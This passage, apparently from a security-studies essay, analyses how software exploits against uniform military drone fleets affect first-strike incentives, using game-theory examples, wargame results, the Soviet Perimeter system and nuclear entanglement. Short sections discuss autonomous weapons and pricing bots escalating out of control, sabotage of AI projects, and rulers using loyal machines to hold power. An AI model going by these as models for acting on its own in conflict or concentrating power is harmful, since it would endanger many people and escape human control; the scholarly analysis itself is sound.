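The threshold also explains why a weaker state may be tempted to strike first. If it expects war and defeat, waiting might be worth −60 to it, and it would then attack even the force of four types. Schneider gives the example of Japan, whose navy ran on oil. The American embargo of 1941 threatened to immobilize that navy, and this weighed heavily in the decision to attack Pearl Harbor. Upgrading a force also discourages a first strike, because the upgraded force does more harm to the attacker if the exploit fails. If the upgrade doubles the rival's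 loss from a failed attack from 50 to 100, the threshold for a rival without fear rises from 0.83 to 0.91. Digital equipment makes a first strike more attractive only if it raises the rival's confidence by more than that.

The case for the stronger side striking first is less convincing. Schneider writes that it would have to destroy its adversary's first-strike weapons. It could bomb jammers or missiles that threaten its satellites, but an exploit can be stored on a laptop in a building it doesn't know about. A pre-emptive attack would help only if it won the war, or most of it, before the weaker side used the exploit, and it might well provoke the weaker side to use it.

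Schneider's examples offer some evidence that militaries depend on digital systems, but none shows that a government felt pressed to attack because of a digital weakness. In one, a US Navy red team broke into the system that manages maintenance for the F-35 fighter without anyone noticing, and she warns that such an intrusion could ground a fleet of the jets. She thought in 2016 that few states, if any, were completely dependent on digital systems. She considered a middle position the most stable, with forces that benefit from networks but can fight without them.

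### Secret advantages and mistaken confidence

So far, both governments have known roughly how strong each side is. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that an exploit makes that unlikely. Nuclear weapons deter because everyone can see what they would do, and a state loses little by showing them off. The Soviet Union drove its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. But a state that threatens to use an exploit must give enough detail to be believed, and that detail shows the target what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, and they conclude that such weapons are better for winning a war than for deterring one.

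The argument draws on a theory that explains many wars as failed bargains. Suppose the strait is worth 100, its owner and the rival could divide the benefits in any proportion, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. If both think the rival has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war. Any deal that gives the rival between 40 and 60 leaves both better off than fighting.

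Now the rival finds an exploit that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. It expects 80 from a war and will not accept less. The owner still believes the rival's chance is 50 per cent and will not concede more than 60, so no deal is possible. If the owner knew about the exploit, it would expect nothing from a war and would accept a deal that gave the rival 80 or more. But the rival cannot reveal the exploit, because the owner would repair the flaw and the chance would return to 50 per cent.

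An owner that suspects a flaw could close part of this gap by itself. If it guessed that the rival's chance was 70 per cent, it would concede up to 80, and the two sides would barely be able to reach a deal. Gartzke and Lindsay expect nuclear states to realise over time that rivals may have broken into their systems, but to keep underestimating how exposed they are.

The danger depends on whether the target detects an intrusion into the systems that control its weapons and whether it can remove it. Gartzke and Lindsay describe these outcomes in a crisis:

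| What the target believes | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| There is an intrusion it cannot remove | The opponent can bluff, or the target may strike early | The opponent can briefly coerce it, or the target may strike early |
| It has found and removed an intrusion | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Gartzke and Lindsay consider a cyberattack more dangerous when the target does not discover it, whereas other writers had concentrated on targets that panic when they do. While the attack stays hidden, the attacker sees no need to back down, and the target raises the stakes further than it would if it knew the truth. Discovery might encourage a settlement, since a target that learns of its weakness has a reason to concede. They think the worst pairing is a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States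 and North Korea, because the strong state is likely to break in and the weak state is unlikely to notice.

They still judged the overall risk to be tiny and the increase slight. In his later work on cyber operations and nuclear weapons, Lindsay also stresses that secret remote access to nuclear command systems is extremely hard to get. Drones are less well guarded, so an undiscovered intrusion may be more likely. On the other hand, governments already disagree about how well conventional forces would fight, and a secret exploit against drones would widen that disagreement rather than upset a balance that both sides thought they understood, as an exploit against nuclear forces would.

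### What the formal models add

*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a technical report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, expresses ideas like these mathematically as a first step toward fuller models. It starts from the game of Chicken, long used to study nuclear crises, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. It then adds uncertainty about whether one or both players can stop the other's missiles before launch.

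Soper (2019), in *A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game*, worked out how calculating players would behave in a game like this. When both have strong cyber capabilities, conflict becomes more likely whatever they know about each other. When only one has them and both know it, the situation is stable because that player stands firm. If they are unsure about each other's capabilities, a one-sided advantage can make conflict more or less likely, depending on what they believed beforehand.

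A simple game with invented payoffs shows why information matters. If only one player yields, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both yield, nothing changes, and if both stand firm, each loses 10. In one solution without exploits, each player stands firm a tenth of the time, so they collide in 1 per cent of crises. If one player has an exploit that cuts its own loss from a collision to 0.5, it will always stand firm, since it would lose 1 by yielding. If the other player knows this, it always yields, and there are no collisions.

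If the exploit is secret and the other player thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it exists, they still stand firm 10 per cent of the time, so 10 per cent of crises in which the exploit is real end in collision. If they think the chance is higher than 10 per cent, they always yield and the collisions stop. If both players have exploits, both always stand firm and every crisis ends in a collision, although both would have been better off yielding.

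These figures show that the same exploit can prevent a war or cause one depending on who knows about it, which the threshold alone would not reveal. A government could not use the figures to estimate its own risk, and the players are always certain that their exploits will work.

### Why such wars have been rare

States have rarely started wars to preempt an attack, which is some reason for calm. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (1995) looked for wars since 1816 that a state had begun mainly because it expected an imminent attack. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter argued that leaders usually fear the political consequences of striking first more than they value the military advantage.

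Few attackers in those two centuries could hope to disable most of an enemy's forces in a single morning. Israel could in 1967, and it destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. If uniform forces make such opportunities more common, the historical rate may understate the risk. Reiter also counted only pre-emptive wars, so his count excludes preventive ones, such as an attack launched because the owner will soon repair a flaw. But a rival that struck first would still face the political consequences he described. It would have to explain itself to its allies and trading partners, and the exploit would not help with that.

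Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan (2019) raise a more technical objection in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*. A state that wants to retaliate through computer networks may have no suitable exploit ready, the effects are uncertain and often small, and using an exploit can sacrifice access that its spies value. Governments therefore have trouble escalating from one cyberattack to a worse one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes a related view, that such attacks ease tensions in a crisis because governments see them as less serious than bombing. It adds that if AI lets attackers gain access quickly, they will feel less need to use an exploit before they lose it, or to plant code in advance, a step that could itself provoke the other side.

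Borghard and Lonergan's argument about readiness applies most strongly to a state that must respond at short notice. A rival planning a disarming strike chooses its own date and can wait until the exploit is ready. Uniformity also weakens the argument that an exploit's effects are small, because one exploit might stop thousands of drones. Their point about uncertainty still holds, and it is the strongest objection to the first-strike argument.

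To have a 0.8 chance of success, the rival needs an exploit that reaches the drones, works on nearly all of them and keeps them out of action until the bombers have finished. If these three conditions are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability of about 0.93, or about 0.97 for a 0.91 chance of success. Few commanders could honestly claim that much confidence in a weapon nobody has used on the real force. With *V* at −30, each probability would need to be only 0.86, but that is still a lot to expect of an untested weapon. Of the three conditions, uniformity makes only the second, working on nearly all the drones, easier to judge.

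Leaders can still overrate their chances, and one who wrongly puts the chance of success at 0.95 will attack just as if that estimate were correct. But doubt about whether the exploit will work, together with the political damage from attacking, will probably restrain a state that does not already expect war.

### Vulnerable forces and vulnerable cities

Some strategists see mutual vulnerability as a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) apply this idea to the race to build AI systems more capable than people. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state close to a decisive lead, by means ranging from hacking to attacks on its data centres. Since every leading project would be vulnerable, no state could expect to win the race by rushing ahead. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to the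 nuclear balance of the Cold War.

Cold War theory suggests that two states with flawed drone fleets would not restrain each other, even if mutual vulnerability can restrain AI projects. Mutual deterrence depended on each side's cities being exposed while its weapons were safe. Exposed cities give a state a reason to avoid war, and attacking first does not protect them if the enemy's weapons survive. But when a state's weapons are exposed, striking first may keep it from losing its means of retaliation. In a passage quoted in Kent's RAND memoir, Schelling therefore thought that an enemy's secure forces could be good for one's own side, because an enemy that fears for its weapons has a reason to use them early.

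Sabotaging an AI project under construction would delay it, but the state that owned it would keep its army and missiles and could retaliate, much as it could after an attack on a city. Disabling drones and air-defence batteries, however, would remove part of the force the owner would retaliate with. In the example based on Kent and Thaler's index, stability was lowest when both forces had a flaw. Soper likewise found conflict more likely when both sides were strong in cyber operations.

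Mutual vulnerability could still deter both sides from striking first if each could use its exploit after being attacked. Suppose the owner also has an exploit that can stop the rival's drones, and its hackers work from buildings that do not depend on the network the rival would disable. The rival would then have to expect its own drones to fail soon after the owner's did, so it would gain much less by striking first. This deters the rival only if the owner's exploit still works after the war starts, when networks change and both sides are looking for intruders. The rival must also know that the owner has an exploit, and the owner cannot prove it without helping the rival repair the flaw.

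## How the owner of a vulnerable force might react

If the owner cannot deter the rival with an exploit of its own, it still has to decide what to do with drones it no longer trusts. Suppose that during the crisis its generals receive an intelligence report that the rival may have found a flaw in the drones' software. They don't know whether the report is true or, if it is, where the flaw is. They can attack immediately, wait, or look for a better option.

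### When early use makes sense

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure depends on four conditions. The owner must expect to lose the force soon, the force must still work, using it now must be better than losing it, and there must be no safer remedy available in time. Strategists were thinking of nuclear weapons, and all four conditions can hold at once for a missile in a silo. The missile works until a warhead hits it, and enemy warheads arrive within about half an hour of launch, which is too little time to strengthen the silo.

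A software flaw fits the premises less well. Radar can detect incoming warheads, but an exploit gives no such warning, and the rival may hold one for years without using it. The owner therefore suspects an attack without knowing when it would come. If the rival's fleet puts to sea, that may indicate the timing, but then the owner's reason to expect an attack is the fleet rather than the flaw.

The most doubtful premise in the case for striking early is that the owner's force still works. If the rival can ground the owner's drones whenever it likes, it can do so as they take off to attack. The more the owner fears the exploit, the less it can expect from striking early. Striking early avoids this problem only if the rival needs time to deliver the exploit, for instance through an update that the drones will install next week.

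Part of the force cannot be used early. Air-defence batteries have nothing to shoot at until aircraft arrive, although fear of losing them might push the owner to launch the drones and bombers they protect. A grounded drone, unlike a bombed missile, may fly again in two days if nobody destroys it first.

Some invented figures show how these doubts affect the decision. Suppose the owner rates the harm from peace at 0, from being disarmed and attacked at 100, and from starting a war in which its drones work at 60. If it starts the war and the rival then grounds the drones, the harm is 110, because the owner has provoked a war that it cannot fight. Its generals put the chance that the rival has a working exploit at 80 per cent, and the chance that a rival with an exploit would attack at 90 per cent. The expected harm from waiting is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 100, or 72.

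If the drones were as dependable as missiles in silos, attacking would cost 60 and the owner would do better to attack. Now let *r* be the chance that a rival with an exploit can trigger it as soon as the drones take off. Attacking then costs

60 + 0.8 × r × (110 − 60) = 60 + 40r,

which is more than 72 once *r* exceeds 0.3. A general who argues for attacking tonight because the rival could ground the drones next week has to explain why it could not ground them tonight.

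The chance of a repair matters as much. Even if *r* is zero, a one-in-five chance that a patch is ready in time cuts the average loss from waiting to about 58, and the owner should wait. These generals are also extremely pessimistic in putting their chance of being disarmed at 72 per cent. At 20 per cent, the average loss from waiting would be only 20. The pressure is strongest in a fairly narrow case, when the rival needs a few days to exploit the flaw, the owner needs a few weeks to repair it, and the owner is nearly sure that an attack is coming.

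### Alternatives to attacking

The owner has at least seven options, and several of them carry dangers of their own.

| Option | What the owner gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack early | It uses the drones while they may still work | It starts a war that might never have come |
| Pre-delegate | Commanders can act if headquarters falls silent | A commander may mistake an outage for an attack |
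| Automate retaliation | Retaliation does not need a living commander | Nobody may be in a position to notice a mistake |
| Disperse the units | Bombers have more trouble finding grounded drones | The movement looks like preparation for an attack |
| Take units offline for repair | The flaw disappears, if engineers can find it | The force is smaller until the repair is finished |
| Return to manual operation | Some units keep working without the software | Crews are slower and may lack practice |
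| Stay silent | The rival learns nothing about the owner's fears | The flaw remains, and allies do not prepare |

Whether these measures help depends on where the flaw is. Pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance permission to launch, helps when the weak point is the link between headquarters and the units. It does not help if the flaw is in the drones' flight computers, because the aircraft will not start. Automated retaliation has the same limit, and it may run on the same software that the owner distrusts.

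Repairs can help long before they reach every unit. In the earlier comparison, the rival had to disable 950 of the owner's 1,000 drones before it dared to attack. Once the owner has repaired 51 of them and returned them to service, the exploit can stop at most 949. Working in small batches is safer, because withdrawing the whole fleet at once would disarm the owner as thoroughly as the exploit could. But engineers cannot tell from a vague intelligence report what to repair, and GAO heard that testing a patch can take months. While they search, the owner can at least disconnect the update server without knowing where the flaw is.

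A rival that notices the repairs will realise that its exploit will soon stop working, and in Axelrod and Iliev's model the holder is most willing to use an exploit at that point. This gives the owner a reason to repair quietly. Repairing the flaw in secret is much safer than keeping quiet without repairing it, but secrecy is hard to maintain when thousands of drones need new software and dozens of contractors know why.

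Switching to manual operation is a quicker fallback if the owner has kept enough trained people. A state that dismissed its crews when it bought the software could not get them back in a week. Drones navigated by pilots would hit fewer targets, but the owner could still fight back if its rival attacked.

### Perimeter and the fear of losing command

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear retaliation because it feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could give an order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking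 official in a protected bunker.

In most accounts, Perimeter would also fire rockets to broadcast the launch order to commanders, writes Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He notes that experts disagree about how the system functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), which he wrote with Joshua Schwartz, states without qualification that Moscow did. On either view, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation, and a person in the bunker still had to act. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances.

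Such a system can reduce the pressure to fire early, because a leader who is confident that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The owner across the strait might hope for the same benefit from ordering its drone commanders to attack if headquarters stopped answering.

But Perimeter's sensors also had to detect a nuclear explosion, which is hard to confuse with a computer fault. An exploit causes no explosion, so lost contact would be the drone commanders' only evidence of an attack. If they had orders to attack when contact was lost, an accident like the Starlink outage of July 2025 could start a war. The owner could add a second condition, such as bombs falling on its airfields, but by then the rival's exploit might already have grounded the drones.

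Governments may also want automation because it makes their threats more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that a computer would launch the attack automatically, and others read that people would decide. Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. It made the parliamentarians nine points more likely to support backing down, although they did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable.

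That inconsistency makes the result hard to interpret, and a nuclear threat in support of an invasion is very different from a promise to retaliate with drones. The owner would also have trouble proving that its system existed. Showing the rival the code might reveal another flaw.

Horowitz and his co-authors expect insecure states to accept the most risk. *A Stable Nuclear Future* argues that the more a country doubts its ability to retaliate, the more attractive autonomous systems will seem, and NTI's *Risky Business* reports the same view from Horowitz. His 2026 article also gives reasons to doubt this, because leaders dislike tying their own hands and armed forces want weapons that work and that they fully control. He concedes that the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. Perimeter is only a single case of a frightened government going a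 long way towards automation.

An owner whose fear comes from a suspected software flaw has a further reason to hesitate, because it would be responding to distrust of its computers by giving computers more authority. The Soviet leaders had this reason to a lesser degree, since they doubted that they would survive but could still trust their machines.

### Wars that move faster than leaders can decide

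In all these cases somebody has time to think, but with autonomous weapons there might not be time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) considers a crisis in which two states have deployed swarms of these weapons close to each other. The control software would have to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, by evading or perhaps by striking back before the other side destroyed the swarm. Neither state could test the encounter beforehand, and a glint of sunlight that looked like a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could set off the fighting.

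Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, point to business programs that have run out of control. In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million, and one of the sellers stepped in. In the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010, automatic rules suspended trading before the losses spread further. No authority could suspend a battle between two states in the same way. During the Cold War, officers who received false warnings of nuclear attack had at least several minutes to check them, and Altmann and Sauer fear that the race for speed will leave no time for such checks.

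Uniform software could make such a mistake larger, because every drone that saw the glint would misread it the same way and the other drones might follow.

The argument applies less well to the strait. Altmann and Sauer's swarm reacts to something that looks like incoming fire, while an exploit that shuts down flight computers gives the drones nothing to shoot at and stops them from shooting. The owner can also program its swarm to evade and to strike back only when ordered, though it would lose some drones that way. Altmann and Sauer see this danger only in conflicts where both sides have such weapons. According to Steckler, swarms were still immature in 2026.

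Speed can also frighten the people in charge, a problem Horowitz took up in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject, gives its two themes as faster operations and less human control over choices in battle. He told an NTI audience that fighting at machine speed may bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. In his 2026 article, he explains that leaders of a nuclear-armed state who fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision may pre-delegate the use of nuclear weapons or plan to launch them on warning. Haste also makes people rely on snap judgements.

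A flaw that grounded most of an army in an hour would be about the fastest way to lose a war, so the argument should apply especially to a uniform army. Horowitz's main reply is that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, and a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine their deterrent. That reassures a state whose nuclear weapons are safe. It doesn't reassure a state with nothing to fall back on if its drones fail, but such a state also has no nuclear weapons to fire in a panic.

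### What 580 players did

The best evidence on how people respond to a suspected flaw comes from wargames. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on wargames with 580 players in 115 teams. The sessions took place at American universities, military colleges and a nuclear laboratory; in Norway, Argentina and Thailand; and online. Of the players, 71 per cent were American and 73 per cent were men. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 15 per cent called themselves cyber experts, and 16 per cent nuclear experts.

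Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal forces and had stirred up a revolt to take over a border region. In a second scenario, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan, and the players then answered a survey. Nobody played Other State, so every team faced the same events and Schneider and her colleagues could compare their plans directly.

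Schneider and her colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four groups, which differed only in what they were told about hacking. The first group learned that they had an exploit against Other State's nuclear command system, with a high probability of stopping it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The second learned that Other State had the same kind of exploit against them, and that it was unclear how to remove the weakness. The third group was told both of these things, and the fourth was told neither.

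| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, every team that used them had an exploit. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages mean that nine or ten teams used them. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all of these teams would come from the half with exploits would be about one in 500 or less. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is only about three teams and could easily be due to chance.

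Holding an exploit made teams bolder in other ways. Almost 90 per cent of teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, while teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so. Forty-three teams wrote plans to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on hacking alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, and only four left it out. More than 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. Although the briefing described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, players trusted an exploit more than they feared a vulnerability.

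Fear of a vulnerability mostly discouraged nuclear use. Among players whose team had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some explained that they thought their command system might be compromised or that they would be unable to launch. No team's written plan gave fear of a vulnerability as its reason for using nuclear weapons.

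Worse, the same fear led many vulnerable teams to hand launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. One planned to bring its command system to "an autonomous level". Another delegated the authority to retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell Other State that it had done so. Under that order, hacking alone could have led to a nuclear launch. A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had automatic authority to strike back if Other State used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war. Schneider and her colleagues do not report how many teams chose delegation or automation, so it is hard to say how common the reaction was.

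Several other vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, although they had been briefed that they did not know where it was and had no way to fix it. One player wrote that the vulnerability encouraged a move back to analogue equipment. Leaders who believe they can repair the flaw feel less pressure to strike early, whether or not they are right, but if they are wrong they may leave their forces exposed.

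The games therefore support the idea that players who hold an exploit are tempted to use it more than the idea that frightened owners attack first. Players who feared a flaw made a deliberate nuclear attack less likely but an accidental one more likely.

The same restraint may not apply to drones. Players said repeatedly that avoiding nuclear war mattered more to them than almost anything else, and people don't feel that way about launching a drone. In the second scenario 85 per cent of teams ordered air attacks, but Other State had already invaded, so the figure is weak evidence of whether they would have struck early in peacetime. Schneider and her colleagues also deliberately made the exploit stronger than would be likely against a well-designed command system, so that a mild reaction could not be explained by the exploit being too weak.

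### From players to leaders

Chance decided which teams had an exploit, so the differences between groups are good evidence of its effect on these players. The percentages do not predict how often governments would do the same, because players have about three hours, a few pages of information and a single move, and face no consequences if they are wrong. A president has intelligence agencies, allies and perhaps weeks to decide, and could lose office, a war or his life. Those stakes might make him more cautious than a player or more desperate, and there is no way to tell which from the games.

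Players seemed to take the exercise seriously. In one comparison, 97.5 per cent of people who played online answered a question about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of those who read the same material in a survey. Group discussion may matter more than the players' attention. One player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported that his team-mates had "overruled and impeached" him. Advisers to some heads of state could do the same, while others would not dare to object.

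Surveys reach more people but are even weaker evidence about leaders. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used one in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) to test whether Americans judge an attack by its effects or by the means used. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear attack, even when they considered the damage comparable. If leaders feel the same way, or fear voters who do, an owner may be slower to go to war over a cyberattack that grounds its drones than over a conventional or nuclear attack that does comparable damage.

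That restraint would probably last only until the rival's bombers appeared. Kreps and Schneider's respondents were also judging an attack that had happened, whereas the owner is deciding how to respond to one it only suspects. People who are reluctant to retaliate for hacking might be even more reluctant to start a war because they fear being hacked, but Kreps and Schneider did not ask them about that.

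### Rulers who use the same systems at home

The owner discussed so far risked losing a war or territory. Some rulers would also lose power if their machines stopped. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize or hold power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. A leader with enough capable and loyal machines could do without most of these people, but would then depend on the machines to stay in power.

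Suppose the owner's police watch the capital with the same drones and software that its army uses on the coast. An exploit meant to open the way for the rival's bombers would also blind the police, and a hostile crowd or a group of officers might take advantage of the day or two before service returned. The rival need not intend this and may not even know that the police use the same system.

This raises the expected loss from waiting. In the earlier example, the owner lost 100 by being disarmed and 60 by attacking with working drones, so attacking became the better choice once the chance of being disarmed passed 60 per cent. If being disarmed also means being overthrown, for a total loss of 150, that threshold falls to 40 per cent. War is dangerous for such a ruler too, since it sends loyal forces away from the capital and may end in defeat. If that raises the loss from attacking to 80,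 the threshold rises to 53 per cent.

The idea that a ruler's fear of revolt might lead him to attack another country early is an inference that no study seems to have tested. Schwartz and Horowitz mention a related idea, that leaders who are losing a war may "gamble for resurrection" by taking a large risk because defeat would ruin them anyway. They use it to explain why a government might automate nuclear launch, but it would apply equally to a ruler who expects to lose power when his police drones fail.

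Fear of a coup also affects which other options such a ruler would choose. Pre-delegation protects against a severed link, but it lets officers use the drones without permission, and they might attack the palace. *A Stable Nuclear Future* suggests that a regime afraid of its own military elite might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control. A ruler with uniform drones might make the same choice, accepting a greater risk of accidental attack to avoid trusting his officers. He might also resist taking the drones offline for repair, because even a planned outage would leave the streets unwatched.

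Many rulers who fear coups have long kept a separate guard with its own commanders and weapons, so that no single force can overthrow them. If the guard does not use the army's software, the exploit will not stop it, and the ruler can more safely wait while engineers look for the flaw. The situation is most worrying where a government has given up that separation because a single system was cheaper or easier to control from the top.

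## How an attack on automated forces could draw in nuclear weapons

If a ruler's army and police run their drones on one system, an exploit meant for the army's drones will also disable the police's. An attack on conventional forces can likewise harm nuclear forces that share equipment with them. Suppose the owner across the strait keeps a few dozen nuclear missiles on trucks. The rival, which also has nuclear weapons, does not intend to attack the missiles and wants only to ground the drones, silence the air-defence batteries and take the strait. Whether the owner believes this may depend on which satellites, radars and computers its nuclear and conventional forces share.

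### What conventional and nuclear forces share

Some of the shared systems detect missiles. Until the mid-1980s, the United States used its early-warning satellites only to detect nuclear launches, according to Acton, quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. The satellites now also help missile defences locate conventional missiles. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Moscow attack American satellites. China's air-defence radars help protect both nuclear and conventional forces, according to Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*.

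Nuclear and conventional weapons can be hard to tell apart. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) give the example of China's DF-26, a missile that reportedly comes in a single version able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Russia and the United States both have bombers and fighters that can carry either type of weapon. Some Chinese missile bases control both nuclear and conventional brigades, and some American and Russian ports host both nuclear-armed and conventionally armed submarines.

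Data centres are a newer link between nuclear and conventional forces. Sensors that once produced film or analogue signals now send digital data to a few processing centres. As Schneider explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, these centres sort the data for both nuclear warning and conventional war.

Using the same aircraft and satellites for nuclear and non-nuclear roles saves money, and a government may struggle to justify expensive ones that have only a nuclear role. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, adds that cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American nuclear command system with fewer back-ups. Russia and China publish too little for outsiders to judge whether the same has happened there.

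### From the drones to the missiles

The rival's exploit grounds the owner's drones and shuts down the batteries' computers. Some of those batteries guard the garrison where the missile trucks are parked, so the missiles lose that protection even though the rival hasn't attacked any nuclear computer. The rival also jams the satellite that relays orders to the drones, to slow the owner's recovery. The same satellite carries messages to the missile crews, so they stop receiving them too.

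Next, the rival cuts the power to a data centre that turns drone video into targets. That centre also combines reports from the radars that would detect a nuclear attack, so the warning screens stay blank until the generators start. Then the bombers arrive and begin hunting for trucks carrying conventional missiles, which look much like the trucks carrying nuclear ones.

Acton calls a strike on a system shared by conventional and nuclear forces an "incidental attack" if it is meant to win the conventional war and weakens the nuclear forces only as a side effect. Although the attacker has a sound military reason for every step, the attacked country's leaders see roughly what they would expect at the start of a disarming nuclear strike.

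How alarmed they should be depends on how well they know their own systems. Suppose they are sure that an attack has begun and put the chance that it is nuclear at 1 per cent. They expect a nuclear attacker to blind the warning network with a probability of 0.9. If that network were separate from the conventional forces, a conventional attacker might hit it by mistake with a probability of 0.01. Blank screens would then raise the chance of a nuclear attack to

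(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.48.

If the drones depend on the same network, a conventional attacker has good reason to hit it, perhaps with a probability of 0.3. Blank screens then raise the chance of a nuclear attack only to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.03.

Sharing a network makes each failure much weaker evidence of a nuclear attack, but it also makes failures about 16 times as common. The worst case is an owner whose leaders forget that its network is shared. After a failure, they would put the chance of a nuclear attack at 48 per cent when it should be 3 per cent. This supports Acton's view that simply telling leaders and officers what their forces share could reduce the danger.

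### Three ways to misread a conventional attack

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three mechanisms that could turn an incidental attack into a nuclear war. The oldest is crisis instability, in which a state fears that it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them. Acton expects it mainly in China and Russia, which already worry that the United States could disarm them. If the United States struck a Russian radar to protect its own satellites, Russia might conclude that strikes on its missiles would follow.

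Acton and colleagues think Moscow might respond without firing, by dispersing its mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or threatening nuclear use, and that Washington could mistake any of these for preparations to attack. If American forces destroyed Russia's early-warning satellites, Moscow might begin its launch sequence so that it could fire at very short notice if its radars then detected missiles or stopped working. In the extreme case, Moscow might use nuclear weapons first, probably in a limited strike meant to frighten the United States into stopping.

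In Acton's second mechanism, which he calls misinterpreted warning, the victim reacts because it mistakes a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one, not because it fears for its own weapons. He imagines a war in Europe in which American defences are shooting down Russia's conventional missiles. Russia attacks the American early-warning system to get its missiles through, and the United States concludes that Russia is clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike on American territory.

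The third, the damage-limitation window, arises from American plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they are launched and intercept the rest. These plans depend on satellites and other sensors to find mobile missiles. If an enemy starts destroying the sensors, American leaders may fear that they must act immediately or lose the option. In a preface added later, Acton says he does not believe such a campaign would work against Russia or China. He argues that leaders might still be reluctant to give it up, partly because they may not know how badly it would fail.

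Crisis instability is the main danger for the owner across the strait because it has too few missiles to feel safe. A larger nuclear power would be more prone to the other two dangers, and its drones could contribute to them. If it relied on drones to search for the enemy's missile trucks, an exploit that grounded them would also start to close the damage-limitation window.

Acton thinks responses short of nuclear use are more likely in all these cases. For example, the United States might threaten to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued, or bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review explicitly raised the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton considers this threat disproportionate and thinks enemies might dismiss it as a bluff.

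### Three more risks from hacking

Malicious code is much harder to interpret than a bomb on a radar station, which leaves little doubt that an attack has occurred. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three mistakes that could follow.

A state might mistake espionage for an attack on its nuclear network. A rival has a purely defensive reason to spy on that network, since it wants to know whether a missile launch is imminent. If the state's technicians find the spying code, they may need longer to work out what it does than their leaders have to decide on a response. Even if they establish that it only copies data, the flaw that let it in could also let in something more harmful. The discovery also proves that at least some of the network's defences have failed, whereas a camouflaged missile crew gets such proof only if it is attacked.

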